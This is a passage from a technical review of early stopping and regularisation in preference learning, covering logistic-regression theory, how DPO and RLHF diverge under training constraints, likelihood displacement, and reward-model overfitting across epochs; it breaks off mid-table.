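An L2 penalty adds a multiple of the squared length of the weights to the loss. On separable data, this creates a finite minimum, because the penalty grows without limit as the weights do while the loss can fall only to zero. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, compare weights w_t, obtained by stopping gradient descent after t steps from zero, with the weights u that minimise

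f(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt).

The penalty gets weaker as training gets longer. For every smooth convex loss and every stopping time, the distance between w_t and u is provably at most 71 per cent of the length of w_t. Therefore w_t is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as u, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees.

For the single pair above, the margins from stopping early and from the matching penalty are closer than the theorem requires. At ηt = 10, 100 and 1,000, the matching penalties give margins of 1.63, 3.36 and 5.24, about a quarter less than stopping does. But even a modest difference in the length of the weights can matter for a model that outputs probabilities. Doubling the length of a reward model's weights doubles every margin, which squares the predicted odds.

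Paik and colleagues simulated linear, logistic and Poisson regression, some with more data points than parameters and some with fewer. The weights from early stopping behaved most like those trained with a penalty of ‖θ‖²/(4ηT), which is half the strength of the penalty in Wu and colleagues' comparison. Early stopping and the penalty reached a similar lowest prediction risk, and neither was consistently better.

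As training continues on separable data, the weights from gradient descent and those from penalised training both grow without limit in the maximum-margin direction. Wu and colleagues prove that the distance between them shrinks to zero if the support vectors span all the data and the best penalty is chosen for each stopping time. If the support vectors don't span the data, the two paths can separate. Wu and colleagues give an example with two data points of the same label, (γ, 0) and (γ, γ₂), where 0 < γ₂ < γ < 1. Both points have the same margin under the maximum-margin solution, but the first point alone determines that solution. The second point keeps increasing the second weight, but at slightly different rates under gradient descent and under the penalty, so no choice of penalties keeps the two paths together.

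The separation happens extremely slowly. Wu and colleagues' lower bound grows like the double logarithm of the weights' length, which rises only from 1.5 to 2.6 as that length grows from a hundred to a million. For realistically long training runs, the general factor of up to 3.4 is the more important uncertainty.

### Where stopping matches a KL penalty exactly

The RLHF objective penalises KL divergence between policies, which is a different restriction from an L2 penalty on weights. Paik and colleagues prove that stopping early and a KL penalty give exactly the same result for one algorithm, exponentiated gradient descent, which updates probabilities directly. At each step, it multiplies each probability by the exponential of −η times the gradient with respect to that probability, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

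They state the result for choosing among prediction models, but the algebra is the same for a policy choosing among responses. If the aim is to maximise expected reward, each step multiplies π(y) by exp(η·r(y)). Because the rewards don't change, T steps from the reference policy give

π_T(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(ηT·r(y)) / Z.

This is the optimal RLHF policy for β = 1/(ηT). Training without a KL penalty and stopping at ηT = 10 therefore gives exactly the same policy as training to convergence with a penalty of β = 0.1.

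Stopping ordinary gradient ascent on logits early doesn't always give a policy that is optimal under a KL penalty. In Mei and colleagues' three-response example, gradient ascent can first move the policy towards the second-best response. The optimal policy under a KL penalty always increases the best response's probability the most relative to its starting value, so the policy at that stage isn't optimal for any penalty strength β. Stopping early still keeps the policy near the reference, but it doesn't weigh reward against KL divergence as the RLHF objective does.

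### Noisy labels and more parameters than data

Limiting the distance is useful only if the stopped model is good. Wu and colleagues study this question for logistic regression with more parameters than data points. The inputs x are Gaussian with mean zero, and the label is positive with probability σ(w*·x), where w* is the unknown true weight vector. If x is the difference between two responses' features, this is the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward.

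These results mainly concern problems that meet two conditions. First, the labels contain a constant amount of noise, so even w* predicts some of them wrongly. Second, the inputs vary in at least as many directions as there are examples, so the training data are always separable. Gradient descent will therefore fit every label, including the wrong ones, if it runs for long enough.

For every problem of this kind, with a well-chosen stopping time, the expected loss on fresh data approaches the lowest possible value as the number of examples n grows. The stopped model is also calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities approach the true ones.

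In the simplest version of the argument, training stops when the training loss first falls to that of w*. The inequality above, with w* as the reference point, then shows that one step earlier the weights were at most twice as long as w*. Weights of limited length can't fit much noise, so their loss on fresh data stays close to their training loss. A more general version replaces w* with a truncated copy and works even if w* has infinite length.

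Wu and colleagues prove that without stopping, the expected loss on fresh data goes to infinity and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. Their result holds for any sequence of weights that grows without limit while its direction converges. The loss diverges because, as with the held-out mistakes discussed earlier, some fresh labels go against any final direction, and the loss on them keeps growing. The table for a single pair shows the same growth.

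That argument does not show whether the direction itself is good. Wu and colleagues therefore also study the excess error, which is the model's error rate on fresh labels minus that of w*. They consider problems in which only a few directions matter for the label and the number of dimensions grows like n ln n. With high probability, every linear classifier that fits all the training labels then has an excess error of at least a constant times 1/√(ln n).

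Halving this bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand examples to a trillion. If the length of w* and the total variance of the inputs are fixed, the upper bound on the stopped model's excess error shrinks roughly like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many examples. In this sense, stopping early needs polynomially many samples, while fitting every label needs exponentially many.

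A simulation with 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples shows the pattern at a finite size. The input variance in each dimension is inversely proportional to the square of the dimension's index, and the true weights w* are 1 in the first hundred dimensions and 0 in the rest. These settings imply that w* itself gets about 29 per cent of fresh labels wrong. During gradient descent, the excess loss and excess error both become small at a suitable stopping time, then grow as the model starts to fit every label.

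### Mistaken labels

The results so far assume that the logistic model is correct. But real annotators sometimes make mistakes on easy comparisons, which the Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for when the reward gap is large. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) covers a similar case. Its inputs come from two Gaussian clusters, one for each label, and each label is then flipped with probability p, so even the clearest examples are mislabeled at least a fraction p of the time.

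They prove that stopped gradient descent is still as good as any method can be in the worst case, up to a constant factor, if the variance of the inputs falls quickly enough from one direction to the next. When the variance falls exponentially, the excess error shrinks like (ln n)/n. When the number of dimensions grows like n ln n, every linear classifier that fits all the training labels has an excess error of at least a constant times 1/ln n. Unlike Wu and colleagues' bound, this one holds without assuming that only a few directions matter. In simulations with 972 examples, 3,888 dimensions and a tenth of the labels flipped, the error fell and then rose during training.

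Buna and colleagues describe early stopping as necessary in this setting, but their lower bound applies only to classifiers that fit every training label. A model trained with an L2 penalty doesn't have to fit every label, and Wu and colleagues note that their guarantees are easy to adapt to such a penalty. The theorems are therefore evidence against training to convergence, but they are not evidence that early stopping is better than an explicit penalty.

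Wu and colleagues don't show that fitting every label always gives poor decisions. They accept other researchers' findings that the maximum-margin classifier predicts well in some high-dimensional problems despite noisy labels. Their own theorem on the loss and calibration applies to those problems too, so a converged reward model could rank responses well there and still be far too confident.

### Choosing the stopping time

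The stopping times in these proofs depend on the true model, which is unknown. Wu and colleagues stop when the training loss falls to that of w*, or of its truncated copy, and Buna and colleagues stop when the weights are four times as long as the ideal weights. Both groups present their stopping time as proof that a good one exists and don't offer it as a practical rule.

Wu and colleagues' rule suggests that a practical rule would need an estimate of the training loss of w*. If the model is correct and there are many examples, this loss is close to the average entropy of the labels. If 80 per cent of people agree on every pair, the entropy is 0.50, and a training loss below that means the model has begun to fit noise. Repeated labels on a sample of pairs would give an estimate of this entropy. But it would be one target for the whole dataset, and different pairs can need very different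 stopping times.

Paik and colleagues' bounds require less information. They compare the stopped model with the best weights of length at most b, where the developer can choose b. For logistic regression, the recommended stopping time depends only on b, the features and the confidence level. For example, if there are 10,000 pairs whose difference vectors have length 1, and b is 5, stopping at ηT ≈ 310 gives an expected loss at most about 0.08 above that of the best such weights, with 95 per cent probability. The theorem doesn't assume Gaussian features or a correct model, but it covers only new labels for the same pairs and doesn't provide a way to choose b.

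*A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm* (2026) proposes a stopping time that developers can calculate from the data before training. The rule is for linear models with a single numerical output, and it works best when there are many more examples than parameters. In preference training of large models, there are many more parameters than examples.

### What carries over to reward models and DPO

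The results apply most directly to a reward model that trains only a linear output layer on fixed features. Fitting such a model is logistic regression on difference vectors, so the limit on distance, the comparison with an L2 penalty and Paik and colleagues' bounds hold if each step uses the whole dataset. The results on calibration and sample size also require the difference vectors to follow the assumed distributions.

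Developers normally train all the layers, use a small batch of pairs at each step and replace gradient descent with Adam. Paik and colleagues leave random batches and non-convex losses to future work. With Adam, the number of steps times the learning rate still roughly limits how far the weights can move, but the limit applies to each weight separately and doesn't correspond to an L2 penalty.

Stopping DPO early acts approximately like an L2 penalty on the change in the weights, as long as the weights stay close enough to the reference model for the linear approximation used by Sasaki and Sato to hold. Small changes in the weights can add up to a large KL divergence over a long response, so the distance in weights is only a rough guide to the distance between policies.

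Unlike β, stopping DPO early limits changes to every response's probability, including responses that nobody has labelled, because all the probabilities depend on the same weights. A short run can therefore keep the policy away from some of the bad optima that Fisch and colleagues describe. However, the statistical theorems cover only how well a model predicts labels, not what a DPO policy generates.

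### DPO under a constraint

Stopping early also affects the argument that justifies DPO, because that argument assumes that training can reach any policy. Hu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that DPO and RLHF can lead to different policies when a step limit restricts training, even if RLHF uses the true reward. The theorem also covers other restrictions, such as weight decay and the network's limited capacity.

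The proof assumes that each prompt has two responses, the reference policy gives them equal probability, β = 1, and preference probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1. Let π* be the policy that produces each response as often as people prefer it. Maximising the RLHF objective is then the same as minimising KL(π‖π*), and minimising the DPO loss is the same as minimising KL(π*‖π). Both divergences are lowest at π*. If the restriction excludes π*, different policies can minimise the two divergences.

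For example, suppose people prefer the first response 99 per cent of the time on one prompt and 50 per cent of the time on another, and the policy can't tell the two prompts apart. DPO does best by averaging the preference probabilities, so it produces the first response 74.5 per cent of the time. RLHF averages the reward gaps, which are 4.6 and 0, so it produces that response 90.9 per cent of the time.

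The theorem proves only that the two policies can differ. With a single prompt and two responses, the two methods agree, because a step limit keeps the first response's probability within an interval and both divergences are lowest at the point in that interval closest to π*. A step limit can make the methods differ when several prompts or responses compete for the same limited change in the weights. Treating a step limit as a restricted set is a simplification, because a stopped run may not end at the lowest loss reachable in that many steps.

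Hu and colleagues test the effect of weight decay on a policy with three responses. People's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with π* equal to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the reference policy is 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and β is 0.1. They train one policy with DPO and another with RLHF using the true reward, adding the same penalty, α‖π‖², to both losses. With α = 0, the two policies are almost identical after 100 epochs. As α increases, the policies become very different.

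The test shows that an ordinary penalty breaks the equivalence between DPO and RLHF, but it doesn't test the theorem directly. The theorem compares the two methods on the same set of policies, while the same penalty can restrict each method by a different amount. For example, suppose there are two responses, one is preferred twice as often as the other, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and β = 0.1. At their shared optimum, the DPO loss then has about 23 times the curvature of the RLHF loss, measured in the gap between the logits. Part of the difference between the policies may therefore come from the scale of the losses.

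### What β means in a stopped run

In a stopped DPO run, the effect of β depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. As shown earlier for one labelled pair, a policy trained with β = 0.1 moves away from the reference more slowly at first than one trained with β = 1, but ends up further from it. The two policies are equally far from the reference at about t = 105.

Early in training, when margins are near zero, the policy's log-odds for the winner rise by about βt/2, so β acts like a second learning rate. Adam removes most of this effect because its updates depend little on the overall scale of the gradients. β still affects when a pair's gradient fades. The weight σ(−m) falls from 0.5 to 0.1 once the log-odds have risen by 2.2 at β = 1, or by 22 at β = 0.1.

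Two DPO runs with the same β can therefore end at very different distances from the reference policy, and a comparison of β values at one learning rate and number of epochs may not hold with different settings. The measured KL divergence from the reference describes a finished policy better than β does.

Hu and colleagues argue that developers should judge the DPO loss by how it behaves under the constraints of real training, not by its derivation. To support this, they derive the same loss from a Gaussian model of preferences that is unrelated to RLHF and that they don't believe is true. They don't conclude that DPO is a bad method. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) put the criticism more mildly in a later version of the work, *Explicit Preference Optimization*, where they argue that constraints such as early stopping can obscure DPO's connection with RLHF. They propose losses that don't rely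 on such a connection.

Good results are a sound reason to use DPO, regardless of how it was derived. But those results come from the whole training recipe, including the learning rate and the stopping time, and they don't establish that the policy makes the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence at the stated β.

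## Small experiments that follow the whole path

Training a large language model until its loss approaches the limit is expensive, and with thousands of training pairs it is hard to tell why a particular probability changed. Researchers have therefore studied problems with only a handful of responses, where they can train for as long as they like, and have trained models on a single prompt, where the result has few possible causes.

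### Three responses

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a policy over three responses, A, B and C, with one logit each. In the data, A always beats B and C, and B always beats C, so DPO's loss has no finite minimum. They ran 18,000 steps of Adam with ten random seeds. DPO converged to always choosing A at every β they tested. IPO's loss targets an increase of 1/(2β) in the winner's log-odds against the loser, relative to the reference policy, and IPO stayed near that policy when β was large. With a uniform reference, IPO's optimum gives A a probability of 0.96 at β = 0.1, 0.45 at β = 1 and 0.34 at β = 10.

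DPO got this far partly because it was trained with Adam. With the same learning rate and number of steps, plain gradient descent would raise A's probability only to about 0.98 at β = 1, because its steps, unlike Adam's, shrink with the gradient.

The paper's second experiment is meant to show that DPO removes a response that has never won. But the dataset, as printed, contains only one win of A over B and one of B over A. C appears in neither comparison, so neither the DPO loss nor the IPO loss depends on its logit, and both methods would stay near the reference apart from sampling noise. Adding a win of A over C would fit the paper's description. DPO would then approach probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C, while IPO would leave C with a probability of 0.23 at β = 1 and 0.003 at β = 0.1.

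A third experiment has four responses and preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so DPO has a finite optimum. At β = 0.1, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that IPO favours the fourth response, which beats each of the others 75 per cent of the time, while DPO favours the first. They attribute DPO's choice to the first response's 99 per cent win rate against the second. However, if every pair is equally common, the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their total wins. The fourth averages 2.25 wins in three contests and the first 1.49, so with a uniform reference DPO's optimum also favours the fourth, at any β. The reported result would require some pairs to be more common than others.

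Hu and colleagues repeated the three-response design with labels that disagree. They used the same target probabilities (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) and reference policy as in their weight-decay test. With β = 0.00001, both DPO and IPO had concentrated on the first response after 1,000 epochs. With a large β, both stayed near the reference policy.

This looks like the first experiment, but here DPO does have a finite optimum, at a logit gap of about 69,000 between the first two responses. Adam moves each logit by about 0.001 per step, so it would need some 35 million steps to get there. A gap of 20 already leaves the second response with a probability of about two in a billion, so a plot of the probabilities looks the same whether the optimum is remote or missing. Increasing β does reveal the difference, because it brings the optimum back towards the reference in Hu and colleagues' test but not in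 the first experiment.

### Rare comparisons

Zhu and colleagues simulated their lower-bound example, in which some arms are compared far less often than others, using 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 arms. As they fitted rewards by gradient descent, the loss on fresh comparisons first fell and then rose. They averaged this loss equally over all pairs of arms, so errors on rare pairs count for more than they would if fresh comparisons followed the training distribution.

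They then calculated the best policy for the fitted rewards under KL penalties of different strengths. As the penalty weakened, the policy's true reward eventually fell. With iterative data smoothing, their remedy, the true reward reached the best possible value. They ran only one random seed because the curves depend heavily on which comparisons are drawn, so the simulation shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

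Zhu and colleagues also prove a result that helps explain why one pass over the data often works well. If all rewards start equal, then after one gradient step the difference between two arms' rewards is proportional to the difference between their net wins (wins minus losses). In their three-arm example, arm 1 typically has about 460 net wins after a thousand contests with arm 2. If arm 1 then loses its only contest with arm 3, arm 3 has one net win, so arm 1 still ranks first after the first step.

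If training uses the average loss, the gap between the fitted rewards of arms 1 and 2 is close to its true value of 1 by t = 10, where t is again the number of steps times the step size. Arm 3's fitted reward doesn't pass arm 1's until about t = 600. Stopping training between those times gives the right choice of arm, even though the exact minimiser gives the wrong one.

### A preferred token that loses probability

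In these simulations, every response has its own logit. When DPO trains such a policy on a single pair, it raises the winner's logit and lowers the loser's by the same amount, so the winner's probability can only rise. In a language model, the responses share weights, so training on a pair can lower the winner's probability.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They consider it benign if the probability moves to responses as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. Earlier work had attributed it to limited model capacity, interference between examples, long responses or the initial round of supervised fine-tuning. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with two responses of one token each.

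Each prompt asked whether the model would make a given statement. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on such prompts, each DPO run took 100 steps with β = 0.1. For every pair of tokens, the researchers tried ten randomly chosen prompts and kept the runs in which the loss fell at every step, which left at least five runs per pair. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over those runs.

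| Model | Training pair | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, variants of No |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
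| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, variants of Sure |

The variants differ only in capitalisation or a leading space. The largest fall in the preferred answer's probability, 0.96 for Llama-3-8B, was therefore harmless because the model still said yes. The smallest fall, 0.21 for Gemma-2B, came with a rise in the probability of the opposite answer. The size of the fall is a poor measure of the damage unless we also know what replaces the preferred answer. Results were similar for base models that had not gone through supervised fine-tuning.

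### Why "Yes" can gain from "No" over "Never"

The last layer of a language model computes each token's logit as the inner product of the hidden embedding h and the token's unembedding W. The network computes h from the text so far, and W is a vector of weights specific to each token. Training on a one-token pair moves h in the direction W(winner) − W(loser). This also changes every other token's logit, in proportion to the inner product of that token's unembedding with this direction.

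For example, suppose the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" differ in only one component, which is −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and 1 for "Yes". Training "No" over "Never" increases the matching component of h. Each unit of increase changes the logits by −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". "No" gains on "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains on both. The table shows the probabilities if h moves by two units and the unembeddings stay fixed.

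| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| After | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.72 |

In a real model, training also changes the unembeddings, which pushes the winner's probability up. Razin and colleagues prove that if h is fixed and only the unembeddings train, the winner's probability never falls. When both train, the outcome depends on whether the change in h or the change in the unembeddings has the stronger effect. They also found that, for every pair in their experiment, the part of W(winner) − W(loser) perpendicular to the winner's unembedding was larger than the part along it, which leaves room for tokens unrelated or opposite to the winner to gain.

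### The same fall under a finite target

Razin and colleagues found that the probability of the preferred response fell similarly when they replaced DPO with IPO, whose loss is lowest at a finite margin. Such a fall therefore doesn't by itself show that a loss has no finite optimum.

With one pair and very small steps of gradient descent, DPO and IPO move the weights along the same path, because both losses depend on the policy only through the winner's log-odds against the loser. They move at different speeds, and IPO stops at its target while DPO keeps going. In the example above, the log-odds of "No" against "Never" rise by 2. That is IPO's target at β = 0.25, so IPO would stop there, with "Yes" at 0.72.

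The IPO runs used a β of 0.01, which puts the target at a rise of 50 in the log-odds, a finite but extreme optimum. Larger values of β, which bring the target closer, left the log-probabilities almost unchanged. A finite target can therefore limit the fall in log-probabilities if it is close enough, but it doesn't control which responses gain probability.

### The CHES score

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES), that predicts which pairs will make the winner less likely. Computing it takes three steps, with one pass of the model over the data and no training.

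1. Run the model on the prompt and the winner, take the hidden embedding from which it predicts each of the winner's tokens, and add these vectors up to get H(w).
2. Do the same for the loser to get H(l).
3. Calculate H(w)·H(l) − H(w)·H(w).

The first product measures how much training against the loser also affects the winner. Lowering the probability of the loser's tokens changes the output layer in proportion to the loser's hidden embeddings, which affects the winner wherever its embeddings are similar to the loser's. The second product measures how strongly training on the winner raises the winner's own probability. A higher score therefore predicts a larger fall in the winner's probability. The exact formula for the winner's rate of change gives each pair of positions its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues set all the coefficients to 1 after finding that, on average,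 more than 69 per cent were positive.

Suppose the winner and loser have one token each, and the winner's embedding is (2, 1). If the loser's embedding is (0, 1), the score is 1 − 5 = −4. If the loser's embedding is also (2, 1), the score is 5 − 5 = 0. If the loser instead has two tokens with that embedding, the score is 10 − 5 = 5. Longer losers tend to score higher because the embeddings usually point in broadly similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99 per cent of the inner products between embeddings of different responses were positive. A length-normalised version uses average embeddings instead of sums, which makes the last score 0.

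The score can't explain the one-token experiment because both tokens follow the same prompt, so H(w) and H(l) are equal and the score is always 0. The difference between preferring "Yes" over "No" and preferring "No" over "Never" comes entirely from the unembeddings.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback and trained models separately on five sets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. The higher the scores, the more the winners' average log-probability fell, while in the lowest-scoring set it rose. The order was the same for all the models tested. Two other measures of similarity, the edit distance between the responses and the inner product of their final embeddings, did not identify the harmful pairs. But high-scoring pairs also tended to have longer losers, and the comparison did not include a baseline based on length alone.

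Each run lasted one epoch, which was 16 updates at a batch size of 32. Displacement can therefore begin almost immediately, long before an infinite optimum has much effect on the policy.

### Training a model to refuse

Displacement would matter little if the probability always went to rephrasings of the winner. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often made models better at following instructions, which suggests that displacement is frequently benign. They chose to study refusals of unsafe requests because good replacements are easy to tell from bad ones there.

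One experiment aimed only to make a model refuse unsafe requests more often. It used about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, with two responses per prompt sampled from the model before training. A separate model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred response when both were of the same type.

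DPO had the opposite effect. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell similarly on held-out prompts. Both models already refused most requests, so for more than 70 per cent of the prompts the winner and loser were both refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal over another resembles training it to prefer "No" over "Never", and some of the probability went to answers that complied.

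Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the choice of winner between two refusals was not the cause. Razin and colleagues also trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals, and refusal rates fell in both cases.

### Filtering compared with a supervised term

One remedy is to add to the DPO loss a supervised term that directly raises the winner's likelihood. The term's contribution to the rate of change of ln π(w), the winner's log-likelihood, is proportional to the squared length of that function's gradient, so it can never lower the likelihood. Another is to remove the pairs that cause the problem. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, fewer than 20 pairs.

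Filtering and the supervised term both prevented the fall in refusal rates, and filtering raised the rates more. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs worked about as well, but when more were kept, the rates fell again. The researchers also trained on human-labelled pairs, each containing one refusal and one non-refusal, written by a range of other models. On these pairs, the preferred responses became more likely and the refusal rate did not fall.

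The comparison is good evidence that the choice of pairs matters, but weaker evidence that the score is a good way to choose them. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tend to have low scores, so the filter also selects the pairs whose labels most clearly mark refusal as the better response. A simpler filter would keep only these mixed pairs, but the experiment doesn't compare the two. Ordinary preference data has no such simple label, so the score could be more useful there, though Razin and colleagues leave that question open.

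### A small network with shared weights

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) followed four losses on a problem with four prompts and four possible responses to each. The policy was a network with two layers of 32 units, so the prompts and responses shared weights. The main text describes one labelled pair per prompt, with the other two responses unlabelled, but an appendix describes two winners and two losers per prompt, which would leave none unlabelled.

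Under DPO, the probabilities of both winners and losers fell towards zero, and on some prompts an unlabelled response gained probability, which the DPO loss allows, as shown earlier. DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty when the winner falls below its reference probability, stopped the winner's probability from falling but barely raised it. Adding a supervised term to DPO did raise it, as did the paper's own method, bounded DPO, which limits how much lowering the loser's probability can reduce the loss. But the best policy for bounded DPO on one pair still gives the winner a probability of 1, so the method removes the underdetermination without making the optimum finite.

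Cho and colleagues deliberately trained this network to an extreme and expect real language models to stay closer to the reference. They then tested the same losses on a language model with half a billion parameters, training it for 100 epochs on 1 per cent of UltraFeedback, which is about as many examples as one pass over the full dataset. They used a learning rate 50 to 100 times higher than in their main experiments and ran each method once.

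| Method | Winner's probability | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fell | 372 |
| DPO with a supervised term | Rose towards 1 | 347 |
| DPO-Positive | Rose | 240 |
| Bounded DPO | Rose | 177 |

Adding the supervised term made the winning response's probability rise instead of fall, but the policy still ended up almost as far from the reference as it did with DPO. When asked to solve x² + 3 = 12, the DPO model kept repeating one line of algebra, and the model trained with the supervised term produced a long string of meaningless fractions. A rising probability for the winning response therefore doesn't prove that training has stayed under control.

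## Measurements from language-model training runs

Some of the small experiments ran for thousands of passes over the data, but developers usually train a language model on preferences for a few passes, sometimes only one. The margins are still moderate by then, but the probabilities of whole responses can already have changed by large factors.

### Reward models on a second pass

Reward models often predict new comparisons best after one epoch (a single pass over the training data). To study memorisation, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova trained reward models for three epochs in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026). They used a Llama model with a billion parameters and two sets of human comparisons, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and Community (about 137,000). From the first epoch to the third, accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 65 to 63 per cent on PRISM and from 72 to 69 per cent on Community.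 Longer runs had substantially worse validation scores.

Developers have known for years that reward models can overfit when trained on the same data more than once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes an early OpenAI RLHF system, reports that training the reward model for several epochs quickly caused overfitting and clearly worsened the validation loss. *Command A* (2025), which describes a Cohere model, reports a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when the reward model was trained on the same data a second time.

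In the runs by Verhoeven and colleagues, the training loss dropped sharply after each epoch. Five runs that they continued for ten epochs showed the same drops. Smoothly growing margins wouldn't produce a sudden drop between epochs, so the drops are good evidence that the models had memorised individual pairs. The average gradient size rose over the first three epochs, whereas for a linear model it shrinks as the margins grow. One possible reason for the rise is that a network's margins become more sensitive to its weights during training.

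### What the first pass optimises

During the first pass, every label is new when the optimiser reaches it, so if the pairs arrive in random order, each step follows, on average, the slope of the expected loss on fresh labels. When people disagree, that loss can have a finite minimum even if the loss on the collected labels has none.

Suppose a dataset contains a thousand similar prompts with one label each, and 80 per cent of people prefer the same kind of response to all of them. In the first pass, about 800 labels push the shared margin up and about 200 push it down. These balance at a margin of ln 4, or about 1.39. In the second pass, a large network can tell the prompts apart and fit each label separately. The margins can then grow without limit, including in the wrong direction for the 200 or so prompts whose labels go against the majority preference.

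Stopping after one pass therefore does more than limit how far the weights move. OpenAI's measurements in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* support this. Changing the learning rate by up to 50 per cent made little difference, while extra epochs were clearly harmful. If only the distance mattered, a learning rate 50 per cent higher should have had much the same effect as an extra half epoch.

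A reward model can also overfit when its loss has a finite minimum. Cohere trained the reward model in *Command A* on soft labels, which give a finite best margin for any target probability strictly between 0 and 1, but the model still collapsed on a second epoch. Unless most of the targets were very close to 0 or 1, infinite margins can't be the main explanation for the collapse. Memorising noisy targets can do enough harm to cause one even when the best margins are finite.

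### Which margins grow

Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on different random subsets of each dataset to separate memorisation from generalisation. Each pair was in the training data for 20 models but not for the other five. The researchers compared the average probability that the two groups of models gave to the recorded winner.

PRISM also includes users' ratings of each response, which show how strongly they preferred each winner. On training pairs, the fitted probability rose steadily with the strength of the preference. On held-out pairs, the strength made little difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models waste capacity on memorising easy pairs, because widening margins that already have the right sign still lowers the loss.

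That conclusion is plausible, but neither dataset isolates the effect. The loss for PRISM includes a term based on the same rating gap, which may change how the margins depend on the strength of the preference. The loss for Community has no such term, and the strength of preference still predicted performance on the training pairs much better than on held-out ones. But for Community the researchers had to infer strength from how far different users agreed about the same prompt. Contradictory labels keep a margin finite, so some of the difference may come from the disagreement rather than from a special tendency to memorise easy pairs.

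### Growth inside the network

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, measured where in the network the margins grow. A typical reward model computes its score as the inner product of an output vector W and the response's hidden vector h(y). The margin is therefore

m = ‖W‖ · ‖h(w) − h(l)‖ · cos ψ,

where ψ is the angle between W and the difference of the two hidden vectors. A longer W would widen every positive margin. But in models with one to eight billion parameters, the length of W stayed near its starting value of 1. In the two three-billion-parameter models whose hidden vectors they tracked, the average distance between winner and loser grew during training. Its spread grew too, with a long tail of very large distances.

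W changes little because its gradient, which has length σ(−m)·‖h(w) − h(l)‖, is small early in training, when the hidden vectors are close together, and later, when σ(−m) is small. A developer who monitors only the output layer would therefore miss most of the growth.

The training labels came from another reward model, which served as the true standard of preference, so annotators' mistakes could not affect the results. The trained models still agreed less with that standard on unfamiliar responses. On new prompts, one model's rankings had a correlation of 0.705 with the true rankings. When the responses also came from new language models, the correlation fell to 0.587.

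The growing spread may not have caused this fall, since unfamiliar responses are harder to judge anyway. Hong and colleagues provide one piece of causal evidence that it did. In their experiments, a loss that pushes winners' and losers' scores further apart gave consistently lower accuracy than the ordinary loss. However, the alternative loss also penalises the absolute level of each score, so it changes more than the spread.

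### Reward models that tolerate more passes

Extra epochs have done little harm to other reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a test of reward models, also trains many of them with different base models, data and settings. Of the 18 best models, one for each combination of base model and training data, eight were trained for two epochs. Each was the best run across several settings and random seeds, so these results show that a second epoch can be harmless or helpful, but not that it usually is.

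*RewardBench 2* also reports that extra epochs did not inherently harm the reward models' later use. One use was best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of 16 responses. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every margin would not change which response is picked.

Training a policy is a more demanding test, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal RLHF policy as halving β. The researchers trained policies against 17 reward models using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. Results were similar for reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, provided the reward model suited the policy and its prompts. PPO scores are therefore too insensitive to detect a small loss of quality from a second epoch. The reported scores also come from the best intermediate checkpoint,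 so they exclude any later damage.

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) mentions reward models whose accuracy on held-out comparisons had not fallen significantly after five epochs of training. This is compatible with the rising validation loss in OpenAI's runs, because loss can rise without accuracy falling. In Soudry and colleagues' image classifier, for example, validation loss rose while accuracy improved.

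### DPO runs in which winners become less likely

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open language model, on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The DPO run lasted five to six epochs. They measured how the log-probabilities of held-out text changed from those of the initial supervised model.

| Text | Average change in log-probability | Equivalent change in probability |
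|---|---|---|
| Winning responses | −11.90 | Divided by about 150,000 |
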